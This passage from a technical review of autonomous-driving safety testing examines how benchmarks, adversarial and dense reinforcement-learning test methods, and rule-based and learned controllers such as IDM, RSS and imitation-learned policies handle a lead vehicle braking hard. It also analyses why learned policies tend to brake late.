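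The benchmark has 60 routes, five for each of twelve scenarios, so harsh braking by the vehicles ahead accounts for one-twelfth of the score. A system could crash in all five of those routes and still score 91.7%. *Judge, Then Drive* (2026) reports two recent systems both scoring 88.33%, or 53 successes out of 60. Either system might have passed every harsh-braking route or failed them all. Even a separate result for HardBreakRoute would be based on five runs, and a system can fail a run for an unrelated reason, such as going through a red light afterwards.

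*DriveHierarchy* (2026), a newer benchmark for systems that use vision-language models, lists sudden braking by the lead vehicle as a separate scenario. The described goal is to respond promptly and avoid a rear-end collision without "excessive instability".

### Choosing which cases to run

A fixed script is easy to repeat, and readers can see exactly what happened. *SafeBench* (2022), another CARLA benchmark, uses eight types of pre-crash situation with ten routes for each. But a policy may do well on a script because it has practised almost the same case. Chen and colleagues trained their policy with the lead vehicle's deceleration varying only slightly around 3 m/s² and the starting positions varying by about half a metre. Their successful tests at 3 m/s² with a 16 m gap therefore give little idea of how the policy would perform at 6 m/s² or from a different gap.

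A grid tests more cases by running every combination of chosen values. Alms and colleagues did this for cut-ins, varying both vehicles' speeds, the sideways speed of the car cutting in, and its distance ahead (0 to 60 m). In the lower-speed cases, collision rates ranged from 3.3% for SUMO's own driver model to 25.5% for the fixed-delay human model in Regulation 157.

Such percentages can be used to compare controllers on the same grid, but they do not estimate how often drivers would crash on a road. The grid gives rare and common combinations equal weight. It also includes cases where no driver could avoid a crash and cases where every driver would avoid one. Adding starting distances beyond 60 m would add many easy cases and lower the percentages without any controller improving. A random sample has the same problem unless the experimenter draws the values from realistic distributions.

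Both approaches may miss the particular combination that defeats a controller. A search looks for it deliberately. Kuutti and colleagues trained the lead vehicle itself by reinforcement learning, as an adversary whose reward was

$$r = \min\left(\frac{1}{\text{time headway}},\; 100\right).$$

The adversary drives ahead of the ego vehicle and earns more reward as the gap shrinks, so it learns patterns of accelerating and braking that the ego vehicle handles badly. Each policy faced three adversaries in each of two speed ranges, and each adversary was trained for 2,500 runs. The adversaries repeatedly caused collisions with one deliberately undersized network but never with the two larger ones. The collisions prove that the small network has a fault. The absence of collisions is weaker evidence that the larger networks have none, since a different adversary or a longer search might have found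 one. An adversarial search also does not measure how often the fault would matter in ordinary traffic.

### Dense reinforcement learning

Importance sampling can provide that frequency. Suppose a car in a certain position brakes hard once in 10,000 occasions in ordinary traffic. A test can make it brake hard once in ten, as long as it counts each resulting crash as a thousandth of a crash. The test then produces many more crashes, but the estimated crash rate stays the same on average.

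Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, applied this idea by making occasional hostile changes to otherwise natural traffic. Hand-written rules decided when to make them. In 2023 Feng, Sun and colleagues, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, replaced those rules with a neural network. Their estimate of the crash rate over $n$ test runs is

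$$P(\text{crash}) \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} P(\text{crash}\mid x_i)\,W(x_i), \qquad W(x)=\prod_k \frac{P(u_k\mid s_k)}{q(u_k\mid s_k)}.$$

Here $x_i$ is everything the surrounding vehicles do in run $i$. At step $k$ the traffic is in state $s_k$ and the surrounding vehicles make the manoeuvres $u_k$. $P$ is the probability of those manoeuvres in natural traffic, and $q$ is their probability in the test. The weight $W$ corrects for the difference. The estimate is unbiased if every sequence that could lead to a crash in natural traffic has a nonzero probability in the test.

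The method works in four steps.

1. A model of natural traffic, fitted to recorded driving, controls the surrounding vehicles.
2. At each moment, a measure of how likely a crash is in the next second or so picks out the most dangerous vehicle and the most dangerous thing it could do.
3. The neural network sets the probability that the vehicle does it. Otherwise the vehicle behaves naturally.
4. After each run, the network receives a reward of zero if there was no crash and a negative reward if there was one, with a larger penalty for a crash with a large weight. A few crashes with large weights would make the estimate unreliable, so the network learns to produce crashes with small weights.

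Ordinary reinforcement learning failed at a simpler version of this task because nearly every moment of driving is uneventful, and noise from those moments obscured the rare useful ones. Feng and colleagues therefore removed the uneventful steps and joined the dangerous ones together, which is why they call the method "dense". This removed 99.8% of the steps in their basic experiment, on 400 m of two-lane motorway.

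Testing in natural traffic would have taken 190 million runs to reach the precision chosen for that experiment. The dense method took 91,000 on average, about 2,100 times fewer. Reaching that precision in natural traffic takes roughly 30 crashes, and a crash occurred only about once in six million runs. In the test traffic, about one run in 300 ended in a crash. After weighting, the rates for each type of crash matched those from natural traffic, within the precision of the experiment.

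These results do not cover harsh braking, because the surrounding vehicles could decelerate at no more than 4 m/s². A lead vehicle therefore never brakes at 6 or 8 m/s² in either the accelerated test or the traffic model behind it. The method could include such braking if the traffic model did, but that would first require an estimate of how often drivers brake that hard.

Later work has extended the method. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) uses dense reinforcement learning to build adaptive test environments. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) aims instead to train a policy that is robust to rare events. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) cites the dense method as evidence that learning can expose failures. It proposes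 using maps of risk around the vehicle to give a learner more frequent and more readable guidance.

### What to measure

The collision rate is the share of runs that end in contact, or the number of contacts per hour or per kilometre. A rate per hour does not show how few emergencies there were. Kuutti and colleagues tested each controller for ten hours, and five of the six had no collisions. Harsh braking occurred about once an hour, so each controller faced only about ten emergencies. A controller that crashed in a quarter of such emergencies would have about a one in twenty chance of getting through ten without a collision.

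Some scoring systems ignore impact speed. Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, a single collision with another vehicle reduces a system's score for a route by about 41%, whether it is a light bump or a crash at motorway speed.

Minimum time to collision is the lowest time to collision during a run, and researchers use it to rank runs that end without contact. Khanzada and colleagues leave it blank when no relevant vehicle is getting closer, so that such moments do not count as safe. Their averages are not comparable with those from studies that fill in a large number instead.

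In a full emergency stop, the minimum time to collision mostly reflects the gap left when the ego vehicle stops. If the lead vehicle has already stopped and the ego vehicle brakes at a constant deceleration $d$ to halt $m$ metres behind it, the minimum is usually $\sqrt{2m/d}$. This gives about 0.8 s for the slower controller described earlier, which follows at 40 m and brakes at 6 m/s², and about 0.9 s for the quicker one, which follows at 15 m and brakes at 8 m/s². The measure barely distinguishes the two and slightly favours the closer follower.

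Peak deceleration, the hardest braking that the ego vehicle reached, can distinguish controllers. A high value in an emergency may mean that the controller left little room to brake. Analysts should exclude the moment of impact, which produces a large spike in a simulator with realistic physics. They should also check whether the simulation limits braking. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*, the ego vehicle cannot brake harder than 6 m/s², so every controller that brakes fully has the same peak.

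Average speed helps detect a controller that avoids collisions by driving very slowly. CARLA similarly includes a check that compares the ego vehicle's speed with that of surrounding traffic. If a crash ends the run, however, the average covers only the driving before it, so a reckless controller can have a high average speed because the average includes no slow, careful braking.

### How far the results carry over to real cars

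The most direct evidence comes from Feng and colleagues, who tested a real car, a Lincoln MKZ running the open-source automated driving system Autoware, on two tracks in Michigan. The other vehicles existed only in the traffic simulator SUMO, which the researchers synchronised with the car so that it responded to them as it drove. The crash-rate estimates reached the chosen precision after about 156 runs on one track and 117 on the other. Testing in natural traffic would have taken more than 20 million runs for each.

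This set-up includes the real car's brakes, tyres and computing delays, which most simulation studies leave out. The car did not have to detect a real vehicle braking ahead, so the experiment does not show whether its sensors would have recognised harsh braking in time. The researchers also had no crash rate from public roads to compare with their estimates. The experiment shows that the testing method works with a real car, but not that the simulated crash rates are correct.

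Other researchers combine real cars with virtual traffic. *OVPD* (2026) is a dataset of such tests from an automated-driving competition. Seven of its 15 scenarios cover emergency response.

Kuutti and colleagues offer weaker evidence, from a transfer between two simulators. They trained their policies in a fast approximation of IPG CarMaker, a more detailed vehicle simulator, and then tested them in CarMaker itself. The larger networks still avoided collisions. But the approximation was a neural network trained on CarMaker's output, so the two simulators were bound to behave alike, and a real car could differ from both.

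Jia and colleagues acknowledge that CARLA may differ from the real world and call for more rigorous road tests before a system goes into production. The French government's transport directorate, DGITM (2025), takes a similar view in its guidance. It matches groups of scenarios to audits, simulation, track tests and road tests, and wants about ten essential situations tested in every case.

For a braking lead vehicle, a laboratory can measure some of the missing quantities on a track, including the car's response time, how quickly its braking force builds up and how hard it can brake on a given surface. Using those measurements in the simulator would remove several of the errors in the table of gaps. Sensing errors are harder to reproduce because they depend on light, weather and the appearance of the vehicle ahead. NHTSA's tests also showed that real cars vary between identical trials, whereas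 a simulator without random variation produces the same result every time.

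## How rule-based controllers respond to sudden braking

The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), from 2000, is the rule-based controller that researchers most often compare with learned policies. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing used it in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations* to reproduce traffic jams recorded on German motorways. They fitted it to everyday driving, and its behaviour in an emergency depends heavily on how an experimenter sets it up.

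### The Intelligent Driver Model

IDM computes the ego vehicle's acceleration from its speed $v$, the gap $s$ and the closing speed $\Delta v$:

$$\dot v = a\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{\delta}-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right], \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}.$$

The first part of the bracket accelerates the car towards its desired speed. The last part brakes the car, more strongly when the desired gap $s^*$ is larger relative to the actual gap. If the actual gap is half the desired gap, the braking term is $4a$.

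| Parameter | Meaning | Value in the example | Effect when the lead vehicle brakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $v_0$ | Desired speed on an empty road | 30 m/s | The closer the car is to this speed, the longer the gap it keeps beforehand |
| $T$ | Desired time headway | 1.5 s | A higher value gives a longer gap and earlier braking |
| $s_0$ | Minimum gap, kept at a standstill | 2 m | Little effect at high speed |
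| $a$ | Maximum acceleration | 1.5 m/s² | Almost cancels out at high closing speeds |
| $b$ | Comfortable braking | 2 m/s² | A higher value gives later, weaker braking |
| $\delta$ | How acceleration tapers off near $v_0$ | 4 | Little direct effect on braking |

The desired gap is not the gap at which the car settles. At a steady speed behind another car, the braking term has to cancel the remaining acceleration towards $v_0$, which happens at

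$$s_e = \frac{s_0+vT}{\sqrt{1-(v/v_0)^{\delta}}}.$$

At 25 m/s the desired gap in the example is 39.5 m, but the car settles at 54.9 m, so its headway is 2.2 s even though the headway parameter is set to 1.5 s.

### One second of harsh braking

Suppose that both cars drive at 25 m/s with a gap of 35 m. IDM would not choose so short a gap, so another car must have cut in or a script must have placed the cars there. The lead vehicle then brakes at 8 m/s² for one second, and the ego vehicle has not yet slowed. The lead vehicle's speed is now 17 m/s, the gap is 31 m and the closing speed is 8 m/s. The desired gap jumps to

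$$s^* = 2 + 37.5 + \frac{25\times 8}{2\sqrt{1.5\times 2}} \approx 97.2\text{ m},$$

and the acceleration is

$$\dot v = 1.5\left[1-\left(\frac{25}{30}\right)^4-\left(\frac{97.2}{31}\right)^2\right]\approx -14\text{ m/s}^2.$$

No ordinary car can brake that hard, so the result depends on the simulator's limit on braking. Without a limit, IDM avoids a collision only because the simulated car can brake at this unrealistic rate. If the lead vehicle continues to a stop, the ego vehicle must brake at about 6.4 m/s² from this moment to avoid hitting it. With a limit of 8 m/s², the ego vehicle stops in time. With a limit of 6 m/s², which Alms and colleagues imposed on their ego vehicle to match Regulation 157, it hits the stationary car at about 6 m/s.

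The formula has no response time, so the simulation has to add the one-second delay. It also has no input for the lead vehicle's deceleration, so its braking output increases only as the speed difference grows and the gap shrinks. The table shows this for an ego vehicle still travelling at 25 m/s.

| Time since the lead vehicle began to brake | Braking from a 35 m gap | Braking from IDM's own 54.9 m gap |
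|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 1.1 m/s² | 0 |
| 0.5 s | 5.3 m/s² | 1.6 m/s² |
| 1.0 s | 14.0 m/s² | 4.7 m/s² |

At the gap IDM keeps when driving freely, the ego vehicle needs to brake at only 4.5 m/s² after the one-second delay. IDM commands slightly more than that and soon increases it, so even a car limited to 6 m/s² stops in time. The same controller can therefore avoid a collision from the gap it normally keeps but crash when the experimenter starts it with a gap of 35 m.

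Raising the parameter $b$ from 2 to 4 m/s² reduces the braking in the worked step from 14 to about 9.3 m/s². Someone trying to strengthen the baseline might raise it by mistake, because a higher value looks like better brakes. Treiber and colleagues describe a higher $b$ as a less anticipatory, less defensive style of braking.

### The claim that IDM is collision-free

Treiber and colleagues call the model collision-free, and *Calibrating Car-Following Models using Trajectory Data* (2008) repeats the claim. Their argument is simplest for a stationary obstacle. The constant deceleration that would just avoid it is $b_k = v^2/2s$. At high closing speeds IDM brakes at roughly $b_k^2/b$, and some algebra then gives

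$$\frac{db_k}{dt} = \frac{v\,b_k}{s}\left(1-\frac{b_k}{b}\right).$$

IDM brakes harder than necessary when the required deceleration exceeds the comfortable value $b$, and more gently when it is below $b$, so the required deceleration moves towards $b$ in both cases.

Real brakes limit this correction. With $b$ at 2 m/s² and a required deceleration of 5 m/s², the formula gives 12.5 m/s². IDM still leaves a good margin, because a car limited to 8 m/s² already brakes fully when the required deceleration reaches 4 m/s². Without a delay, IDM should hit a stationary obstacle only if the obstacle appears too late for full braking to prevent a collision.

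*Evaluating Parametric Car-Following Models in Naturalistic Congestion* (2025) tested five car-following models on 60 recorded sequences of congested driving. IDM, the Gipps model and a cruise-control model had no collisions, while the other two, which lack a firm minimum distance, did. The sequences were not tests of emergency braking.

The formula can also make a stationary car reverse, because it gives a negative acceleration when the gap to the car ahead is less than $s_0$. *Limitations and Improvements of the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM)* (2021) analyses such failures and proposes changing the equations instead of patching the code. Because the fixes can differ, two studies with IDM as their baseline may use slightly different controllers.

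### Cruise control with automatic emergency braking

Many production cars divide the response to sudden braking between two systems. Adaptive cruise control keeps a set speed or headway in normal traffic, using moderate braking. Automatic emergency braking stays inactive until a collision looks imminent and then brakes hard. The Australian Government's *Australian Design Rule 98/01* (2021) says its purpose is to avoid rear-end and pedestrian collisions or make them less severe, so a collision at reduced speed can still count as a partial success.

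The handover from cruise control to emergency braking matters most when the lead vehicle brakes suddenly. Suppose both cars are travelling at 25 m/s, 40 m apart, when the lead vehicle brakes at 8 m/s² to a stop. The cruise control responds after 0.5 s but can brake at only 3 m/s². With cruise control alone, the following car would hit the stationary car at 15 m/s. Emergency braking at 8 m/s² can prevent the collision if it reaches full force within 2.5 s after the lead vehicle starts braking. Without the cruise control's earlier braking, the limit would be 1.6 s.

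At the 2.5 s deadline, the time to collision is 1.5 s. A system that starts braking only at that value leaves no time for the brakes to build up force. An earlier trigger avoids this problem but increases the risk of needless hard braking, which was the carmakers' objection to the US standard.

A simulated car with cruise control but no emergency braking is a poor stand-in for a production car. It may crash simply because the experimenter left out the system meant for emergencies.

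### RSS as a safety layer

RSS can act as a safety layer on top of any controller, including a learned one. The layer leaves the main controller's action unchanged until the gap falls below the RSS safe distance, then brakes.

In this example, the ego vehicle again starts 35 m behind the lead vehicle. It can brake at 6 m/s² and takes 0.5 s to respond, during which it can accelerate at up to 2 m/s². The safe distance is about 30 m at the start, but it rises as the lead vehicle slows at 8 m/s² and exceeds the actual gap after only 0.2 s. The closing speed is then 1.6 m/s and the time to collision is about 22 s, so a time-to-collision alarm would not trigger. If the ego vehicle begins braking half a second later, it stops with about 4.5 m to spare.

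Because it responds early, the layer also restricts ordinary driving. With a response time of 1 s instead of 0.5 s, the safe distance in this example is almost 48 m, and the layer would have been braking before the lead vehicle braked. A controller that normally follows at 20 m would trigger it constantly. If a learned policy has few collisions with such a layer in place, researchers also need to run the layer with a simple controller to find out how much the policy contributed.

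### Gentle braking in advance: the Fuzzy Safety Model

RSS and the fixed-delay driver in Regulation 157 do nothing until a threshold is crossed, and then brake firmly. The Fuzzy Safety Model, the regulation's other reference driver, adds a range of milder responses. According to Olleja and colleagues, it uses two danger scores, each between 0 and 1. The proactive score rises when the car is no longer driving defensively, and the critical score rises when an accident is imminent. While the critical score is zero, braking is proportional to the proactive score, reaching a comfortable 4 m/s² at a score of 1. Once the critical score is above zero, braking can reach 6 m/s².

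The fixed-delay driver can brake at about 7.6 m/s², which is harder than the Fuzzy Safety Model can brake. To stop the car from 25 m/s in the same distance, the Fuzzy Safety Model's full braking has to take effect about 0.4 s earlier.

Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre developed the Fuzzy Safety Model. In *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (2022), they compared it with RSS and the two models then in Regulation 157. They found that anticipation did much to reduce the number of cases classed as unpreventable. They also judged the Fuzzy Safety Model the best of the four at classifying cases from real traffic data, and it went into the proposal to amend the regulation.

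The centre had already criticised a Japanese proposal to use a model of an attentive driver to define which cases are preventable. Presenting the centre's concerns, Ciuffo said the model lacked proper validation and questioned how well it represented real drivers. The Fuzzy Safety Model is open to a similar objection, since its developers ran the comparison. According to Olleja and colleagues, the traffic data came from everyday motorway driving, and the Fuzzy Safety Model often braked for vehicles in the next lane that never crossed the lane marking.

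Alms and colleagues later reran the centre's code on cut-ins and added SUMO's own driver model. These are the shares of simulated cases that ended in a collision:

| Driver model | Up to 60 km/h | 70–130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-delay driver | 25.5% | 26.9% |
| Cut-in rule in Regulation 157's main text | 14.9% | 20.8% |
| Fuzzy Safety Model | 5.6% | 11.5% |
| RSS | 5.3% | 10.4% |
| SUMO | 3.3% | 9.9% |

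RSS, which does not brake gently, did slightly better than the Fuzzy Safety Model. Their advantage over the fixed-delay driver may therefore come mainly from recognising danger early, and less from braking gradually. SUMO's result is not comparable, because its ego vehicle detects a lane change the instant it begins. These figures are all for cut-ins, so they do not show how the models would rank behind a lead vehicle that brakes in its own lane.

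### Model predictive control with a risk term

Model predictive control plans ahead at every step. It predicts the next few seconds for different sequences of braking and acceleration, chooses the sequence with the lowest total cost, applies its first action and then plans again. A simple cost with a risk term could be

$$J=\sum_{k=1}^{N}\left[w_v(v_k-v_0)^2+w_u u_k^2+w_r R_k\right],$$

where $v_k$ is the predicted speed at step $k$, $u_k$ is the acceleration, $R_k$ is an estimate of danger and the weights $w$ set the priorities. A larger $w_r$ makes the car give up more speed and comfort to avoid predicted danger.

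How well the plan works depends on how accurately the controller predicts what the lead vehicle will do. Half a second into the 35 m example, the lead vehicle has slowed to 21 m/s and the gap is 34 m. If the controller assumes that the lead vehicle will hold that speed, braking at 0.24 m/s² is enough, but if it assumes that the lead vehicle will brake to a stop at 8 m/s², the ego vehicle needs to brake at 5.1 m/s². A risk term calculated from the first prediction would add almost no penalty.

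*Risk Monitoring and Mitigation for Automated Vehicles* (2023), from Graz University of Technology, added a risk module of this kind to a camera-based cruise control. In simulated Euro NCAP tests, the share of collisions avoided in edge cases rose from 0% to 47%, though with a baseline of 0% it could only stay the same or improve. The target was stationary throughout, so the tests covered whether a car recognises an obstacle and brakes in time, but not whether it keeps a safe distance from a moving vehicle or notices that vehicle starting to brake.

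### An IDM that adapts to risk

IDM itself can include an estimate of danger. Yao and Luo (2026), in *SEIDM*, multiply its braking term by a risk factor raised to a power $r$. Apart from some smoothing where the two ratios are nearly equal, the factor is

$$\text{risk} = \max\left(\frac{2.7\text{ s}}{\text{time to collision}},\; \frac{T}{\text{time headway}}\right).$$

A factor above 1 strengthens the braking and a factor below 1 weakens it. Setting $r=0$ gives the ordinary IDM. The headway ratio captures the risk of following closely at equal speeds, when time to collision gives no warning.

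Yao and Luo mainly wanted to shorten IDM's long following distances. In their CARLA simulations, cars with a desired speed of 100 km/h drove at 95 km/h, and the gap under IDM settled at 102.7 m, a headway of 3.9 s. With $r=0.6$, the gap fell to 83.6 m and the road carried 23% more vehicles per hour.

Yao and Luo also tested sudden braking with two cars, starting from those gaps and with a response time of 1 s. Neither version collided. The final gaps were 17.45 m for the new model and 17.96 m for IDM. The gap shrank by 66 m with the new model and 85 m with IDM because the new model started 19 m closer and finished at almost the same gap, though Yao and Luo take the smaller loss as a sign that it responds better. Both final gaps also match the distances at which the two formulas settle at about 10 m/s, so the lead vehicle apparently slowed to that speed and did not stop. The test therefore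 shows that a somewhat shorter gap was still ample, but not that the risk factor prevents collisions.

In the worked step with the 35 m gap, the factor would raise the braking from 14 to nearly 16 m/s², but any realistic braking limit would cap both at the same value. The factor can help only earlier, while the car can still brake harder. Half a second after the lead vehicle starts to brake, the factor adds only about 0.4 m/s².

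Other changes to IDM can instead make it too cautious. Yao and Luo tested a variant by Derbel and colleagues that adds $0.4v^2/b$ to the desired gap. At 25 m/s, with $b$ at 2 m/s², this adds 125 m. Most of the cars in the simulated traffic never moved.

### What a win over IDM proves

RSS, the Fuzzy Safety Model, the Graz controller and Yao and Luo's version of IDM all use an explicit estimate of danger without needing a learned driving policy. When a risk-aware learned policy beats a default IDM, the advantage may therefore come from the risk estimate, which an engineer could have added to the rules.

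The learned policy's advantage may also come from the set-up. In the 35 m example with brakes limited to 6 m/s², IDM crashes if it takes a second to respond but stops in time if it takes half a second. A learned policy that acts on every 0.04 s time step would beat the slower version even if it had learned nothing useful about danger. To find out what learning adds, researchers need to give both controllers the same response time, braking limit and danger estimate, and tune the rule-based controller's parameters on the scenarios used to train the policy.

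## Why standard learned policies can brake too late

An engineer can trace IDM's late braking to its formula or to the limits the simulation imposes. A learned policy has no such formula, so the explanation lies in its training. The causes differ between reinforcement learning and imitation learning.

### Reinforcement learning: rare emergencies and average reward

A policy trained by reinforcement learning improves mainly in situations that occur during training. In the simulations by Kuutti and colleagues, emergencies occur about once an hour and the policy makes a decision every 0.04 s, so an emergency lasting three seconds accounts for only 75 of every 90,000 decisions. Because nearly all the experience comes from ordinary following, a Q-function's ratings for a short gap and a high closing speed are little more than guesses extrapolated from calmer traffic.

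Training usually finds better actions by adding random variation to the policy's choices. This works poorly for emergency stops because they require sustained braking. Suppose the variation in acceleration has a standard deviation of 2 m/s² and is independent at each 0.04 s step. Over one second, the 25 variations largely cancel, and their average has a standard deviation of only 0.4 m/s². A policy that would otherwise coast will practically never average 6 m/s² of braking by chance. It could learn to brake harder gradually, but if the penalty for a crash is the same at every impact speed, braking a little harder and still crashing adds almost nothing to the reward.

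Cautious policies also get little practice at short following distances. Once a policy has learned to follow at 40 m, it is seldom 15 m behind another car, though a sudden cut-in could leave it there.

Even with plenty of experience, the policy with the highest average reward may be one that sometimes crashes. Suppose the reward is one point per metre, each training run lasts 20 s, and the ego vehicle starts 40 m behind a lead vehicle travelling at 25 m/s. Closing the gap to 15 m earns 25 extra points. But in one run in 1,000 the lead vehicle brakes hard, and the ego vehicle crashes if it has closed the gap, with a penalty of 10,000 points. The expected penalty is 10 points per run, so closing the gap raises the average reward by 15 points, even though it causes a crash about once every five and a half hours of driving.

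The penalty would have to exceed 25,000 points for the longer gap to be the better choice, but a large, rare penalty is hard to learn from. At 50,000 points, the longer gap is better by an average of 25 points per run, while the reward for following closely has a standard deviation of about 1,600 points. Reducing the random error in the average reward to 25 points takes about 4,000 runs. An objective that gave extra weight to the worst runs would count the crash more heavily without a larger penalty.

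Short runs also favor following closely. Once the ego vehicle has closed up, it travels at the lead vehicle's speed, as it would with a larger gap, so the gain is 25 points however long the run lasts. In an hour-long run with equally frequent hard braking, the expected loss from crashing would be well over 1,000 points, so following closely would lower the expected score.

Discounting, which many methods use to reduce the value of later rewards, has much the same effect as a short run. If the reduction is 1% per 0.04 s step, for example, a crash four seconds away counts for 37% of its full penalty and one ten seconds away for 8%. The immediate gain from following more closely therefore easily outweighs the risk from a braking event that might come minutes later. A reward for speed also discourages early braking, because the car loses progress if it slows for a lead vehicle that does not stop.

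Training can be designed to counter these tendencies, for instance by putting a braking lead vehicle in every run, as Chen and colleagues did.

### Imitation learning: errors that accumulate

Imitation learning fits the policy to situations that the recorded driver reached. When the policy drives, its own small errors take it into situations that the driver never reached, where it has nothing to imitate and is more likely to err again. This is known as compounding error. Kieto (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, quotes the standard bound, which comes from Ross and Bagnell:

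$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + O(T^2\epsilon).$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the policy's expected cost over $T$ steps, $J(\pi^*)$ is the recorded driver's, and $\epsilon$ is the policy's error rate per step in the situations that driver encountered. The square appears because an early error can leave the policy off course for every later step. At 20 decisions a second, a one-minute drive has 1,200 steps. If the policy errs once in 10,000 steps and never recovers, it spends about 70 of the 1,200 steps off course on average. If it recovered immediately, it would average 0.12 steps off course.

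In car-following, the error can shrink the gap to the lead vehicle. A policy that drives 0.5 m/s too fast for ten seconds ends up 5 m closer. If the recorded drivers always slowed earlier, the policy has no example of what to do at that distance, including when the lead vehicle brakes.

Braking is also scarce in ordinary recordings. Only 2% of Kieto's 236,882 training samples contained any braking, or about four minutes out of 3.3 hours. A policy that never braked would match the expert's braking in the other 98%. Kieto observed the trained policy drive for hours without a collision, so compounding error does not always cause a crash. But there were no other vehicles on the road, so the policy had no lead vehicle to hit.

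A close match to the expert's commands therefore does not guarantee good driving. *Beyond Planning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of DIVA, a driving system trained in CARLA. One learned to copy the expert's pedal and steering commands, while the standard version learned to reproduce the resulting motion. The command-copying version matched the expert's steering more closely on recorded data, but on 52 difficult routes its driving score was 62.0, compared with 69.3 for the standard version. This score is the share of the route completed, with deductions for infractions. The command-copying version also lacked two training aids that the standard version had, so the choice of training target may not explain the whole difference.

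Short tests can miss errors that build up slowly. *Benchmarking Autonomous Driving Planners Across Leaderboards* (2025) therefore evaluates policies on both single scenarios and long routes.

### Copying the car's own recent motion

In recorded driving, a car that is braking now was almost certainly braking a tenth of a second ago. A policy that receives its own recent speed and acceleration as inputs can therefore match most of the recording by repeating its previous action. In a three-second stop recorded at ten frames a second, this rule is correct in 29 of the 30 braking frames and wrong only in the first, when the driver starts to brake. But when the policy itself drives, it has no earlier braking to repeat, so the rule never starts the stop.

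Researchers call this *causal confusion*, because the policy relies on something that accompanies braking instead of what causes it. In *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking*, Hiratsuka, Takada and Kawano (2026) suspect it in their own policy, which they entered in a challenge run in AlpaSim, an NVIDIA simulator that regenerates camera images from recorded drives. The policy receives five recent measurements of the car's own motion but only two camera frames, taken 0.1 s apart, and the earlier frame has about a fifth as many pixels as the later one. Half a second after a lead vehicle 35 m ahead begins to brake at 8 m/s², the distance to it changes by only about 1% between the two frames. Brake lights would help, but the car's own motion is a much clearer signal.

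In one test, Hiratsuka and colleagues replaced the camera images with black frames and had the policy predict the recorded car's position 2.5 s ahead. For the basic version, the average error rose from 1.03 m to 1.41 m. The images clearly helped, but the error was still small without them, so a low prediction error is weak evidence that a policy will react to a vehicle ahead.

They tried to remedy this by training a further version with its motion history, apart from its current speed, hidden in half of the samples. It ran into something ahead in 31% of runs, no better than the basic version's 30%. But the extra training lasted only three passes through the data, compared with twelve for the original, so the result doesn't rule out causal confusion as a cause.

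Wang and colleagues saw a similar shortcut in DIVA. When the network received the car's acceleration as an input, it could infer its previous command and copy it. After a gear change briefly interrupted the engine's pull, the car could then keep accelerating too gently. On the 52 routes, the version with this input and a related leak of future information completed 82% of the distance, compared with 92% without them. Wang and colleagues do not report this copying as a cause of late braking.

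### Averaging over braking and not braking

Suppose that a group of recorded situations looks the same to the policy. In 30% of them the driver braked at 8 m/s², and in the rest the driver did not brake. If the policy outputs a single deceleration $a$ for all of them, its average squared error is

$$0.3\,(8-a)^2 + 0.7\,a^2,$$

which is smallest at $a = 0.3 \times 8 = 2.4$ m/s². Its average absolute error is

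$$0.3\,(8-a) + 0.7\,a = 2.4 + 0.4\,a,$$

which is smallest at $a = 0$.

No driver in the recordings braked at 2.4 m/s². At that rate, a car takes 130 m to stop from 25 m/s, while a lead vehicle braking at 8 m/s² stops in 39 m. With a response time of 0.5 s, the ego vehicle would need a gap of about 104 m to avoid a collision.

Fitting by absolute error delays braking instead of weakening it. The fitted output is the median of the demonstrations, so it stays at zero until more than half of them brake and then jumps to 8 m/s². As the lead vehicle slows, the share of demonstrations that brake in similar scenes rises. If that share takes half a second to rise from 30% to 50%, the ego vehicle travels another 12.5 m at 25 m/s before it brakes.

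Wang and colleagues give this explanation for delayed braking, and they changed DIVA's training to counter it. Let $e$ be the predicted position or speed minus the expert's, so that a positive value means the predicted car is too far ahead or too fast. In braking situations they use the loss

$$\ell(e) = \begin{cases} 4\,|e| & \text{if } e > 0,\\ |e| & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With this weighting, the prediction switches to stopping once the probability that the expert stops exceeds 20%, instead of 50%. If the same weights applied to deceleration in the example, the expected loss would be $4 \times 0.3 \times 8 = 9.6$ for not braking and $0.7 \times 8 = 5.6$ for braking at 8 m/s², so the fitted policy would brake fully.

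The heavier weight also causes more needless braking. At the 20% threshold, the expert would have driven on in four cases out of five. Wang and colleagues limit this by using the heavier weight only around hazards and emergency braking.

Their evidence that the change helps is weak. Without it, the driving score on the 52 routes fell from 69.3 to 65.0, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from a loss of 12.4 points to a gain of 3.9. Only four of the routes tested emergency braking, so the experiment had little chance of detecting a benefit there.

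Some newer policies avoid averaging by learning a range of possible plans and drawing one at random. In the example, such a policy would draw a plan without braking 70% of the time. If it drew a new plan every half second, the chance that it had still not braked after three draws would be about one in three, assuming the draws were independent and the chance of drawing a braking plan stayed at 30%. The policy of Hiratsuka and colleagues draws one plan every half second. Averaging eight draws instead hardly changed its score (0.512 against 0.517), so there is no sign that disagreement between its plans was a major problem.

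Averaging affects only situations that the policy cannot tell apart. If brake lights or a shrinking gap distinguish the two groups of demonstrations, a network that detects these cues can learn a different response for each.

### An expert that knows more than the learner

In simulation, the demonstrations often come from a program with access to the simulator's exact data. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) argues that such a program can drive well and still give poor demonstrations. It may brake for a pedestrian the policy's cameras cannot see. It also has the exact speed and acceleration of every vehicle, so it can drive with very small safety margins.

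When the vehicle ahead brakes, an expert that knows its exact deceleration can wait until the last safe moment to respond, but the policy imitating that expert has to estimate the deceleration from its sensors. If the policy copies the expert's timing, it has no margin for error in that estimate. Two scenes that the expert can tell apart may also look identical to the policy, which then learns an average of the expert's two responses.

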